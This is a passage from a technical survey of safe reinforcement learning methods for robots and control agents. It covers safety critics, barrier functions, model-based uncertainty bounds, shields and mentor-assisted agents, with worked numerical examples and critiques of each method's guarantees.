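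It is less clear how much of this improvement came from pessimism. Raising α from 0.05 to 5 barely changed performance. However, the new critic led to fewer failures than a group of 20 ordinary critics whose disagreement measured uncertainty.

Thomas and colleagues simulated four robots that had to move forward. Three had to avoid falling, and the fourth had to avoid touching the ground with its head. SMBPO predicted ten steps ahead and earned similar or higher reward than methods without a dynamics model, with a fraction of their violations. It still had some violations, and it collected its first data with a random policy. Both papers plot their results as curves averaged over four or five runs. Thomas and colleagues did not compare SMBPO with the conservative critic because the critic's code was unavailable.

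### Labels from a sensor

*A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) presents PECTS, a method designed for dynamics with random noise that starts without knowing the dynamics or the safe region. At every step, a sensor labels nearby states as safe or unsafe, so the agent can detect obstacles before it reaches them. In the paper's simulations, the sensor is a laser scanner with 36 beams and a range of five metres.

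From the labels, PECTS trains a barrier function h, a network whose output should be positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. An action is acceptable if the expected value of h at the next step is at least 95% of its present value. The robot can therefore approach a wall, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. Because the exact expectation is hard to compute, PECTS uses a stricter test:

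h(predicted next state) − L √v ≥ 0.95 h(present state)

Here v is the total variance of the predicted next state, and L, which was 1 in the experiments, limits how fast h can change with distance. For the simplest robot, √v is about 0.0013 if the model has learned the noise correctly. If h falls by 1 per metre towards a wall, the robot may approach at up to 0.93 metres per second where h is 0.4, but only 0.18 where h is 0.1.

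The agent simulates many random action sequences, replaces the parts that fail the test, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted reward. If it finds no acceptable sequence after five attempts, it ignores reward and tries to restore its safety margin, with no guarantee of success.

Kaypak and colleagues trained five policies for each task and tested each on 200 episodes. The table compares PECTS with PETS+SC, a similar planner that uses an ordinary safe-or-unsafe classifier, and with PPO-Lag, a standard method without a planner. Each cell gives the share of safe episodes, then the average reward or the share of goals reached.

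| Robot and task | PECTS | PETS+SC | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, circle | 100%; 1,195 | 100%; 1,275 | 97.9%; 1,234 |
| Unicycle, goals | 100%; 99.9% | 100%; 90.8% | 94.5%; 89.8% |
| Car, circle | 100%; 1,154 | 89.5%; 1,239 | 94.0%; 1,262 |
| Car, goals | 100%; 98.0% | 100%; 77.4% | 84.8%; 3.4% |
| Robot with momentum, circle | 100%; 1,107 | 100%; 1,149 | 100%; 1,270 |
| Robot with momentum, goals | 100%; 100% | 100%; 99.5% | 86.4%; 99.3% |

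PECTS was the only method with no unsafe episodes in any of the six settings. On the circle tasks, it earned 6% less with the unicycle and 13% less with the robot that has momentum than the best equally safe method. Much of the safety seems to come from the sensor and the planner, since PETS+SC shares both and was unsafe in only one setting.

Compared with the methods of the early 2020s, PECTS can learn about a wall without hitting it, and it explicitly accounts for random motion. However, the table covers only trained policies. Kaypak and colleagues do not report how many violations occurred during training, when the agent often found no acceptable plan, so the results don't show that PECTS is safe while it learns.

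Its formal guarantee covers a short time and requires the learned safe region to lie inside the real one and the model's errors to be smaller than the margin left by the test. In an example episode with the car, the best bound on the probability of leaving the safe region within 25 steps (half a second) stayed close to zero, but the bounds for 40 and 50 steps rose near walls. A full episode of this task, driving in a circle, lasts 1,000 steps.

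The designer also builds into the sensor information that the earlier methods had to learn. When the robot with momentum approaches an obstacle, the sensor treats the robot as larger by an amount proportional to the square of its speed. Braking distance also grows with the square of speed, so the sensor's output in effect indicates which states are irrecoverable. Kaypak and colleagues regard the need for such complex sensors as a limitation.

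### Newer safety critics

Recent work on safety critics often tries to measure the critic's uncertainty. *SEVI* (2026) presents a critic that estimates both the risk of an action and its own uncertainty, and hands control to a recovery policy based on both estimates. Disagreement among five critics can also measure uncertainty, but a single network is faster, which matters when a robot has to check every action before taking it.

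Disagreement between critics can be a useful warning of danger. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) trains a safety policy in advance and switches to it when an action looks dangerous. The best safety policy allowed no mistakes in three training runs, while the worst allowed more than 25. In a pole-balancing task, every mistake happened after the agent had switched to the safety policy, so it had recognised the danger too late. In a typical failure, the critics disagreed strongly just beforehand, probably because the safety policy had little training in those states.

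A recovery policy can also hide that the main policy never learned to be safe. *SafeExplorer* (2026) tests for this by switching off recovery after training. On a simulated four-legged robot with an unreliable recovery policy, only SafeExplorer's main policy still worked.

Final performance is a poor measure of safety during learning, so *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks, also measures how far each method exceeds its cost budget over the whole of training. P3O, the method with the highest learning efficiency, also had the largest violations on seven of eight tasks, and on one of them it exceeded the budget by more than 100% on average. But fast learning and safety do not always conflict. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), algorithms given learned information about safety usually had fewer failures or learned the task better than the same algorithms without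 it.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent with a sufficiently permissive safety filter can eventually get as much reward as it could under the hard constraint itself. A critic that permanently overestimates danger is not permissive enough if it rejects actions that the best safe policy needs.

### Learning from failures that become rarer

A critic that learns from failure signals has no evidence about which actions are dangerous until the first failure, because every label before then is "safe". The conservative term can make it rate unfamiliar actions as riskier, but the critic still cannot distinguish the harmless ones from the fatal ones. Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that an agent that learns only from failure signals must fail a few times.

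The problem gets worse as the agent improves, because it fails less often and so collects fewer examples of failure. Suppose the agent has recorded a million steps, 100 of them failures, and trains its critic on random batches of 256. Only about one batch in 39 will contain a failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) warns that the critic may then forget dangers it had already learned. Its method stores safe and unsafe experience separately so that every batch can contain both. This prevents forgetting, but it reuses the same 100 failures and cannot reveal a new kind.

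Rare yes-or-no signals can also destabilise training. *COP-Q* (2026) reports that its method was no longer safer than a simpler one when the only safety signal was whether the robot was still upright. Training became particularly unstable with two of the robots.

The agent can avoid some failures by learning from examples collected elsewhere. In the car task, Bharadhwaj and colleagues gave the critic 1,000 labelled examples before training, which significantly reduced failures. *CAPSULE* (2026) first trained its dynamics model on existing data and then had fewer violations than competing methods. However, someone has to collect these data, and another robot may fail in the process.

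With a list of unsafe states or a sensor, an agent can learn about some dangers without failing first, but only dangers that the designer anticipated. A laser scanner detects a wall, but it may not detect that the floor in front of it is wet. If the robot has driven only on dry floors, its model will underestimate the braking distance on the wet floor, and the barrier function will allow a speed at which the robot can no longer stop before the wall.

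## Staying safe under every plausible learned model (2025 to 2026)

A robot that has driven only on dry floors is safer on a wet one if its model includes how uncertain each prediction is, because it can then treat the wet floor as unknown instead of expecting to brake as usual. Several recent methods for continuous control learn a model with error bars and require safety under every model within them. The algorithms for budget constraints combine optimism and pessimism in a similar way, but only in problems small enough that every state can be listed.

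### Error bars around a learned model

In these methods, the next state is an unknown function of the present state and action, plus random noise:

s′ = f(s, a) + noise

From its data, the agent computes a best estimate μ(s, a) and an uncertainty σ(s, a), which is small near the data and grows further away. The plausible models are all the functions f̃ that stay inside the error bars everywhere:

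|f̃(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ β σ(s, a) for every s and a

The multiplier β sets the confidence level. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second brakes, and the error bars put its speed one step later between 8.5 and 9.5. The plausible models then include one that predicts 9.4 but not one that predicts 9.6.

If the model is a Gaussian process and the true dynamics are as smooth as the designer assumes, the error bars contain the true dynamics with high probability. For robots with many measurements, designers usually train several neural networks and use the disagreement between their predictions as σ, but no comparable theorem covers this method. The networks may also all make the same wrong prediction if the sensors don't detect a change, such as a wet floor.

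To certify a policy, the agent would have to find the plausible model under which that policy has the highest expected cost. With few states, it could work backwards from the last step and pick the worst value inside the error bars for every state-action pair. A continuous world has infinitely many pairs, and even a coarse grid with 20 values for each of six state measurements and two controls has 25.6 billion cells (20^8). The agent would also have to repeat the calculation for every policy it considers. Practical methods therefore replace the exact worst case with something easier to compute.

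### SOOPER: charging for uncertainty

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* presents SOOPER, an algorithm that starts with a safe baseline policy and has to keep the expected discounted cost of every episode within a budget d. To judge an action, the agent predicts the cost of taking it and following the baseline policy from then on. It uses only the best estimate of the dynamics, but adds a penalty for uncertainty at every step:

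predicted cost = E[ Σ γ^t ( c(s_t, a_t) + λ σ(s_t, a_t) ) ]

If λ is large enough, this prediction is at least as high as the cost under the worst plausible model, so the agent doesn't have to search for that model. Where the dynamics are well estimated, σ is small and the prediction is close to the true cost.

The theorem requires a very large λ:

λ = C γ (1 + √n) β / ((1 − γ) σ_noise)

Here n is the number of state measurements, σ_noise is the standard deviation of the noise, and C is the highest cost per step (or a bound on the Gaussian process's kernel, if that is higher). With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and σ_noise = 0.1, λ is 5,940. An uncertainty of 0.001 at every step, a hundredth of σ_noise, adds about 594 to the prediction, although the real discounted cost cannot exceed 100. The uncertainty would have to be below 0.000002 to add no more than 1.

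Before each step, the agent adds the cost so far to the discounted predicted cost of the action its new policy proposes. If the total is below the budget, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, the baseline policy acts.

Suppose the budget is 5 and the cost so far is 3. The first proposed action has a discounted prediction of 1.5, for a total of 4.5, so the agent takes it. Assume this step incurs no cost. The next proposed action has a discounted prediction of 2.5, which would bring the total to 5.5, so the agent hands over to the baseline policy. This handover fits within the budget because the prediction of 1.5 was calculated as if the baseline would take over immediately after the first action.

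That reasoning is sound if each action has only one possible outcome. If outcomes are random, the prediction of 1.5 is only an average, and the rule as printed can let the expected cost exceed the budget even with a perfect model. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a rough track, where a cost of 9 is unavoidable, or to a clear road, where the baseline policy incurs no cost. The average is 4.5, so the rule allows the action. If the agent reaches the clear road, its cost so far is zero, so the rule also allows a second action that is sure to add 4.5. The expected cost for the whole episode is (9 + 4.5)/2, or 6.75.

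The theorem states that the expected cost is at most 5, but the rule raises the budget after a lucky outcome without subtracting the cost the agent would incur after an unlucky one. A correct rule would divide the budget among the possible outcomes before the agent acts. With 9 already allotted to the rough track, the agent could incur a cost of only 1 on the clear road.

### Learning to avoid the handover

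SOOPER improves its policy in simulation, where a violation does no harm. A simulated episode ends when a real one would switch to the baseline policy. The agent's final reward is then a pessimistic estimate of the reward the baseline would have collected from there.

Suppose the baseline policy would earn at least 10 after a handover. A bold route that collects 4 before the handover is then worth 14. A route that stays within the budget and collects 20 is worth more, so the agent learns to prefer it. If the best such route collects only 12, the agent keeps the bold one and accepts the handover. The simulation needs no constraint because the lost reward already discourages handovers, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can solve the problem.

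Thomas and colleagues also in effect ended simulated episodes when danger occurred, but they needed a penalty large enough to outweigh any reward. In SOOPER, the baseline policy determines the final reward, so the designer doesn't have to choose it.

The agent also needs an incentive to explore where its model is poor, because the uncertainty penalty may at first make the best safe policy look unsafe. The agent can only correct this by gathering data, sometimes where it expects little reward. SOOPER therefore adds a bonus proportional to σ to the simulated reward, while uncertainty still makes the safety check stricter.

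The regret over N episodes is at most on the order of Γ^3.5 √N, where Γ is the most information that roughly N log N observations could provide about the dynamics. This bound implies a shrinking average regret per episode only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N, as it does for very smooth dynamics.

### What a known safe policy buys

In experiments, SOOPER learned to drive a remote-controlled race car to a goal behind three tyres, despite delays in the car's controls and in the camera system that tracks it. The car receives 60 commands per second. The safe baseline policy came from a simulator. Over five repetitions, SOOPER kept the measured cost within the limit throughout learning and ended with roughly twice the baseline policy's reward.

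The baseline policy also spares the agent the risky estimation phase that the algorithms for budget constraints need when they start without one.

Starting from a safe policy is not enough if the agent then changes it without a fallback. SOOPER's designers compared it with three methods, all of which began with the same baseline policy:

- SAILR, which also hands over to a backup policy
- CRPO, a standard constrained method with no safety guarantee during learning
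- Primal-Dual, another such method, which adjusts a price for cost

SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five simulated tasks, whose dynamics differed from those the baseline policy was trained on. It performed about as well as, or better than, every competitor that also stayed within the limit. Compliance was measured by averaging over 128 episodes, so single episodes may have exceeded the limit.

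SOOPER also learned safely from camera images in a task where a cart swings up a pole, and it performed nearly optimally. In a navigation task, it started from a policy trained on 2 million recorded steps and outperformed the same competitors while staying safe. Recording that many steps at the race car's 60 steps per second would take about nine hours of driving, and someone would have to do it safely.

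The theory requires the baseline policy's true cost to be no higher than the best safe policy's from every state, which is stricter than staying within the budget from the starting state. If the car is one metre from a wall and every policy would crash, the baseline may crash too, but it must limit the damage as well as any other policy could. A policy that keeps well clear of the tyres could be safe from the starting state and still drive badly between two of them, which is where the new policy might hand over to it.

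### Testing policies on a sample of models

A policy that is safe under a large and varied sample of plausible models is likely to be safe under the true one. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in an algorithm called SBSRL.

1. Before the first episode, it draws M random models from a Gaussian process prior.
2. Before each episode, it moves any prediction of these models that lies outside the current error bars to the nearest edge.
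3. It looks for the policy with the highest reward under the best estimate, among those whose expected cost is at most d − Δ_ζ under all M models.
4. The agent follows this policy for one episode and updates the error bars.

The limit applies to the whole policy's cost averaged over random outcomes, so, unlike in SOOPER, lucky outcomes cannot restore the budget.

For the guarantee, at least one of the M models has to lie within a distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. The agent doesn't know which one, so it enforces the constraint on all of them, and the margin Δ_ζ covers the remaining difference. If a random model is close enough with probability p, all M miss with probability (1 − p)^M. To keep this below δ, the agent needs

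M ≥ log δ / log(1 − p), where p = exp( −n (B²/2 + φ(ζ)) )

Here n is again the number of state measurements. B limits how much the true dynamics may differ from the prior estimate, and φ(ζ) grows as the required distance ζ shrinks. The table uses δ = 5%.

| State measurements n | B | φ(ζ) | Chance that one model is close enough | Models needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 22% | 12 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.25% | 1,208 |
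| 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.0000002% | about 1.45 billion |

A designer could reduce the number by accepting a larger ζ, but the margin grows with it:

Δ_ζ = ζ √n T² C / σ_noise

For an episode of T = 50 steps, with n = 4, a maximum cost per step of C = 1 and noise of 0.1, the margin is 50,000 ζ. To keep the margin within 1 unit of the budget, ζ must be at most 0.00002, or one five-thousandth of the noise. Vignola and colleagues describe the number of models the theorem requires as a conservative worst-case bound. They report that far fewer were enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee safety with fewer models.

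The designer must supply a prior estimate of the dynamics, the kernel and the bound B. At least one policy must also stay a known distance below the budget under every initially plausible model. The agent can find this policy by planning with the prior, so the designer doesn't have to provide it. But the prior must be good enough to certify a safe policy before the first episode. It can come from a simulator or recorded data if the designer can bound its errors.

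### Exploring before or while earning reward

Whether an agent explores before it pursues reward affects how much reward it loses by being cautious. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) also learns a probabilistic model and combines optimism about the dynamics with pessimism about safety. It first explores without regard to reward, then looks for the best safe policy. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* points out that the agent may earn very little while it explores, because ActSafe's theory covers only the quality of the final policy.

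From the start, SBSRL chooses the most rewarding safe policy for which the model's total uncertainty along the planned path exceeds a threshold. The threshold changes the choice only when the most rewarding safe policy overall would not be informative enough. Once no safe policy meets the threshold, the agent stops exploring, because the remaining uncertainty is too small to affect reward or cost much. It reaches this point after at most on the order of Γ³/ε² episodes, where ε is the permitted loss of reward, so halving ε at least quadruples the bound.

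Vignola and colleagues compared SBSRL with two versions of ActSafe on a pendulum swing-up task. One version explored for the first three episodes and the other for the first five. SBSRL reached an optimal policy sooner than either. On this task and a cart-pole task, it also satisfied the constraint in every episode and achieved nearly optimal reward.

A version that enforced the constraint only on the average model violated it on both tasks. Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars rover did badly for the same reason when it planned without correcting for uncertainty.

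Vignola and colleagues also tested SBSRL on a race car. It used an ensemble of neural networks and had recorded drives to learn from beforehand. Over three repetitions, it earned more reward than the initial policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout. A version that used the networks' average cost estimate had higher costs during training. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the tyres, so a limit above zero would permit light contact.

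### Building sets of likely next states

The size of a model's past errors can also show how far to trust it, without any assumption that the dynamics are smooth or the noise Gaussian. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) present ReCORS, a method that checks a policy using conformal prediction. Conformal prediction turns errors on held-out data into a region likely to contain new outcomes.

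1. A neural network predicts the states that the policy will visit over K steps.
2. The method compares such predictions with real trajectories that the network did not see in training, and records the largest error in each trajectory, with a weight for each step.
3. It chooses a radius that at least 90% of new trajectories should stay within. With 900 recorded errors, this is the 811th smallest.
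4. For a new starting state, it draws a region of this size around each predicted state, adjusted by the step's weight. The starting state passes if none of the regions touches an unsafe state.

The recorded errors come from both the network's inaccuracy and the randomness of the world, so the regions account for both. The regions are valid only for trajectories from the same source as the recorded ones. If the policy changes and leads the robot to new places, the errors recorded under the old policy may be smaller than the new ones, and the designer has to collect new trajectories.

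To certify the policy as a whole, Ma and colleagues check many random starting states. If a share v of N states passes, the probability of a safe episode is at least

( v − √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ) ) (1 − α)(1 − δ)

They used N = 2,000, δ = 5% and α = 10%, where α is the permitted share of trajectories outside the regions. Even if every starting state passes, the formula gives only an 83% probability of an episode without an accident, so the certificate would be compatible with an accident in about one episode out of six.

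The formula also assumes that the regions are reliable for each starting state separately, but conformal prediction normally guarantees reliability only on average over all starting states. If half the starting states pass and all the coverage failures occur in that half, the guaranteed share of safe episodes is 40%, but the formula gives 45% before its allowance for sampling error.

Ma and colleagues compared ReCORS with five safe reinforcement learning methods in seven settings. When a robot had to balance a pole on a cart, ReCORS guaranteed safety with high probability for at least 50 steps, while none of the other methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20. In the drone settings with simple limits on position, the methods RESPO and CRPO also had long guarantees, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost in place, which earned minimal reward. ReCORS earned much more reward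 with a comparable guarantee.

Some competing methods earned more reward than ReCORS, but they were very unsafe in every such case. For example, CRPO earned more reward with a simulated running robot but was the least safe method tested on it.

These guarantees cover the trained policy, not the learning phase. ReCORS first trains its model on random actions, which may cause accidents. SOOPER and SBSRL need a good enough prior to be safe from the first episode. ReCORS needs less prior knowledge, but it has to be trained where failures do no harm.

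### A backup computed in advance

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) gives the agent a simple backup controller and a certified region that the system never leaves under that controller. Before each action, a Gaussian process predicts where the system would go if the agent took the action and then switched to the backup. The agent may take the action if the predicted path, including its margin of error, avoids unsafe states and returns to the certified region within a set number of steps. Otherwise the backup takes over.

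With a tolerated risk of 0.01% per action, an episode of 1,000 steps has a guaranteed safety of 90%.

Goodall and Belardinelli compared this shield with DMPS, a shield that uses the exact dynamics, and with CPO, a constrained method without a backup. Each cell gives the average reward and the share of safe episodes at the end of training. DMPS ran on an easier, noise-free version of the tasks.

| Task | Gaussian-process shield | DMPS | CPO |
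|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, with a target speed | 30.7; 100% | 65.1; 100% | 152.0; 98.0% |
| Car on a mountain | 91.3; 100% | 81.2; 100% | −30.4; 99.5% |
| Navigation around an awkward obstacle | 22.9; 100% | 20.2; 100% | 15.3; 93.9% |
| Hopping robot | 1,000; 100% | 1,000; 100% | 1,005; 97.6% |

The shield was perfectly safe at the end of training on all ten tasks, but violations occurred earlier, before the Gaussian process had enough data for reliable error bars. On the first task in the table, the shielded agent earned less than half the reward that CPO did because of its caution.

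With the hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never acted. The reward of 1,000 is the bonus for staying upright for 1,000 steps. The certified region was evidently too small for the robot to leave it and be sure of returning. Goodall and Belardinelli derived the backup controller from the simulator's dynamics, so the designer may need to know a lot about a system whose dynamics are assumed to be unknown.

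### How the safe region and the model limit each other

All these agents can collect data only where they know they are safe, but they need data to find out where else they would be safe. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) analyses how far an agent can expand its known safe region by alternating between collecting data there and using that data to find where else it would be safe. The paper's "feasible zone" is a safe set that the agent can stay inside under every transition its model still allows.

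Yang and colleagues' algorithm, SEE, first finds the largest feasible zone under the current model. It then explores that zone completely and uses the results to rule out transitions, including some outside the zone. If this makes the zone larger, the algorithm repeats both steps. The zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less certain. Eventually the algorithm reaches what they call an equilibrium, where exploring the zone no longer improves the model and the model no longer enlarges the zone.

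They also prove that the zone can grow only if data from inside it reduce uncertainty outside it. This requires some form of continuity, such as a limit L on how quickly an action's effect can change.

Suppose a robot stands one metre from a drop. A push at setting u moves it u metres, but the robot knows only that a push at setting 0 has no effect and that each unit of setting adds at most 2 metres (L = 2). A push at u could therefore move it up to 2u metres, so settings up to 0.5 are safe. The robot tries 0.5, moves half a metre, and returns to its starting point. A push at a higher setting u can then move it at most 0.5 + 2(u − 0.5) metres, so settings up to 0.75 are safe. If the robot keeps trying the new limit and returning to the start, the limit rises to 0.875 and approaches the true limit of 1.

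The equilibrium can also exclude safe actions. Suppose the robot's only settings are 0, 0.5 and 1. After trying 0.5, it calculates that a push at 1 could move it 1.5 metres, so it never makes that push, even though the robot would stop just short of the drop. If the designer had known that L = 1, the robot could have certified the push as safe. The largest zone the agent can reach therefore depends on its prior knowledge as well as on the world.

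Yang and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics, so one trial is enough to learn what an action does. If each push could vary by up to 0.1 metres either way, the robot would need many trials to learn the average, and even then it could not safely aim beyond 0.9 metres. The Gaussian noise that SOOPER and SBSRL assume in their theory has no upper limit, so no push would be certain to be safe. This is one reason those methods limit expected cost instead of requiring the agent to stay in a safe set under every possible outcome.

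Computing the equilibrium is also hard, because finding every transition that the data and L rule out is equivalent to the clique decision problem, which is NP-hard. Yang and colleagues therefore use a faster test that finds only some of these transitions. In their experiments on classic control tasks, the algorithm expanded the zone without a violation and reached the equilibrium within a few iterations.

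*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* allows bounded random noise and does not need the resets between episodes that SOOPER and SBSRL require. Its agent plans a path that is safe under every plausible model and informative under at least one of them. The agent either follows the path as predicted and reaches the informative place, or strays from the prediction, which is also informative. After a finite time, it knows the dynamics well enough to perform within a noise-dependent tolerance of the best safe policy it can reach.

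That best reachable policy may not be the best safe one. The guarantees of this method and SBSRL cover only policies the agent can reach from its initial safe policies through a continuous series of safe ones. For example, if the merging car described by Roknilamouki and colleagues starts by driving slowly and changes its policy only gradually, it will never discover that accelerating hard is also safe, because the policies in between could cause a collision.

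## Asking for help in unfamiliar situations (2020 to 2025)

The merging car could learn that accelerating hard is safe if a driving instructor took the wheel and demonstrated it. An agent with a mentor doesn't need a safe policy of its own, because in a situation it doesn't understand, it can let the mentor choose the action and learn from that choice. Each request takes the mentor's time, so the number of requests counts against the agent, in addition to any lost reward.

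### Why an agent cannot try everything and stay safe

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that an agent that explores enough to become asymptotically optimal in every computable environment cannot also stay safe where fatal traps remain within reach. An environment is computable if a computer could calculate its probabilities. An agent is asymptotically optimal in an environment if its expected future reward approaches the best it could still get from its current position. Even a trapped agent can meet this standard. The two-action argument showed that an ignorant agent may make a fatal first choice. This result shows that an agent is in danger even when the standard it must meet does not penalize past mistakes.

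Suppose a robot has stepped off a ledge ten times and survived, and from then on it stays away from the edge. One possible environment behaves exactly like the real one until the eleventh step off the ledge, then gives the maximum reward forever. The robot has observed nothing that rules this environment out, so to be optimal there as well, it has to step off again. The same argument applies after each further step off the ledge. If each step carries the same small risk of destruction, the robot is certain to be destroyed eventually.

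The theorem makes three main assumptions.

- The real environment never offers nearly maximal reward forever. Otherwise the agent could stop looking for something better. (Cohen and colleagues note that the asymptotically optimal agents known so far try everything even without this assumption.)
- The agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to destroy itself, with a probability of success that stays above some fixed level. If these opportunities end, Cohen and colleagues call the agent "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its capacity before it could no longer destroy itself.
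- The agent cannot exclude any computable environment in advance. An agent whose designer limits how abruptly the world can change may dismiss the ledge that suddenly leads to paradise, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

The theorem doesn't specify how soon the agent will be destroyed. To avoid destruction, the agent has to leave some questions unanswered. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, although it bothered him that he might be missing out.

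### A mentor who does the exploring

Cohen and colleagues also present Mentee, an agent that explores only by letting a mentor act. Mentee asks more often when it expects the mentor's actions to reveal a lot about the environment or the mentor's policy. There is only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of asking falls to zero. In the limit, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position.

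In experiments, Mentee acted in a 10 by 10 grid with reward dispensers and traps. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and each of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help on about 7% of steps.

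Mentee is safe only when it explores. Between questions, it chooses the policy with the highest expected reward according to its beliefs. If those beliefs are wrong about an unfamiliar square, it can walk into a trap.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this danger with an agent that also acts cautiously by itself. The agent begins with one prior over world models and another over policies the mentor might be following. The world models may depend on the whole history and need not have recurring states. At each step, the agent does the following:

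1. It ranks the world models by their current probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a level β.
2. It values each policy by the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, and picks the policy with the highest such value.
3. It draws one world model and one mentor policy at random from its beliefs, and computes what that mentor would earn in that world. If the result exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, the agent asks the mentor to act. It also asks whenever the pessimistic value of every policy is zero.

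Suppose an agent can take a road or a shortcut over a bridge. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

| World model | Probability | Value of the shortcut | Value of the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound bridge | 70% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Slow bridge | 20% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Bridge that collapses | 8% | 0 | 0.5 |
| All others | 2% | | |

With β = 0.85, the first two models are enough, and the agent takes the shortcut. With β = 0.95, it must also keep the third, so the shortcut has a value of 0 and the road 0.5. If the agent then draws the first model and a mentor who takes the shortcut, the mentor's advantage is 0.4. The agent asks for help if this advantage exceeds a random amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, which happens with probability 20%.

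The safety guarantee covers events that have never happened before, even ones the designer hasn't thought of or cannot define. For an event E, such as the collapse of a bridge, consider a "fatal twin" of the true world model, which makes identical predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as the agent keeps this twin among its models, it will not choose an action that causes E. Over the agent's whole lifetime, the probability that it is the first to cause E is at most

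(1 − β)/(c w)

where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is the twin's prior probability divided by w. The mentor may still cause E, and after that the theorem no longer prevents the agent from doing so. The agent's models must also be complex enough to detect E.

If w and c are both one in a thousand, a 5% limit on the risk requires β = 0.99999995. The agent would have to consider a huge number of models, many of which may predict that harmless actions are fatal. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, because this can raise the probability of the true model. But this does not change c, because both models predict the same observations until E happens. Even if w rose to almost 1, β would still have to be 0.99995.

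Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of asking falls to zero. They assume that the true world is among the agent's models, that the mentor's policy is among its mentor models, and that real rewards stay above some positive minimum. The agent can outperform the mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses heads or tails with equal probability, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 0.5, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is.

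These results hold in the limit and do not bound how many questions the agent asks or how long it takes to catch up with the mentor. In a forum post about the agent, also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen expects a more pessimistic agent to need more observations before it starts acting. The comparison with the mentor starts from the agent's current position, so an agent that had fallen into a trap could still match the mentor from there.

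The full agent is impossible to run in practice, because it would have to update its beliefs over an enormous class of models and plan for the worst of them. Cohen's later doctoral thesis (2023) develops a fast Gaussian process method, which could let pessimistic agents estimate uncertainty with less computation.

### Why the total risk has to vanish

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace beliefs about whole worlds with a measure of distance between situations. In each of T rounds, the agent sees a situation x_t and either chooses an action a_t or asks the mentor. Let μ_t(x, a) be the chance that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all the rounds is then the product

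μ_1(x_1, a_1) × μ_2(x_2, a_2) × … × μ_T(x_T, a_T)

Regret here is the mentor's product minus the agent's. Standard learning theory requires only that the average loss per round go to zero, which is too weak for an agent that must survive every round. For example, if the risk per round over T rounds is 1/√T, increasing T from 100 to 10,000 lowers that risk from 10% to 1%, but it also lowers the agent's chance of survival from 0.003% to about 2 in 10^44. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to go to zero as T grows, so an agent that has to operate for longer must be more careful from the first round.

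They also require the number of questions to grow more slowly than T. To make this possible, they assume that an answer given in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then

| μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L · |x − x′|

They call this local generalization. Unlike ASE's analogies, it doesn't require the designer to say which pairs of actions are alike, and the agent doesn't need to know L.

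### When the agent asks

Suppose, for example, that a delivery robot meets slopes between 0 (level) and 1 (very steep) and can cross each one or take a detour. The mentor crosses slopes up to 0.6 and takes the detour around steeper ones, but the robot doesn't know this threshold. At each slope, it predicts the mentor's action and asks for help unless the mentor has already recommended that action on a slope within 0.1 of the current one. So far, the mentor has answered "cross" at 0.30 and "detour" at 0.80.

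| New slope | Prediction | Nearest answer with the same action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | cross | 0.30 | crosses alone |
| 0.75 | cross | 0.30, too far | asks and learns "detour" |
| 0.55 | cross | 0.30, too far | asks and learns "cross" |
| 0.64 | cross | 0.55 | crosses alone, wrongly |

At 0.75, the robot had an answer from only 0.05 away, but that answer was to take a detour, so it couldn't justify crossing. At 0.64, the robot makes a mistake. If L is 1, this adds at most 4 percentage points of risk, because the mentor would still have crossed at 0.60, which is 0.04 away. The added risk could still be fatal if the robot met such slopes every day, so the robot has to use a smaller distance when it has more rounds left.

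For one-dimensional problems like this, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm with explicit limits. It divides the line into intervals of width 1/g, asks for help once in each interval it encounters, and reuses the answer there. After T/g rounds in the same interval, it splits the interval in half and asks in the half that has no answer yet.

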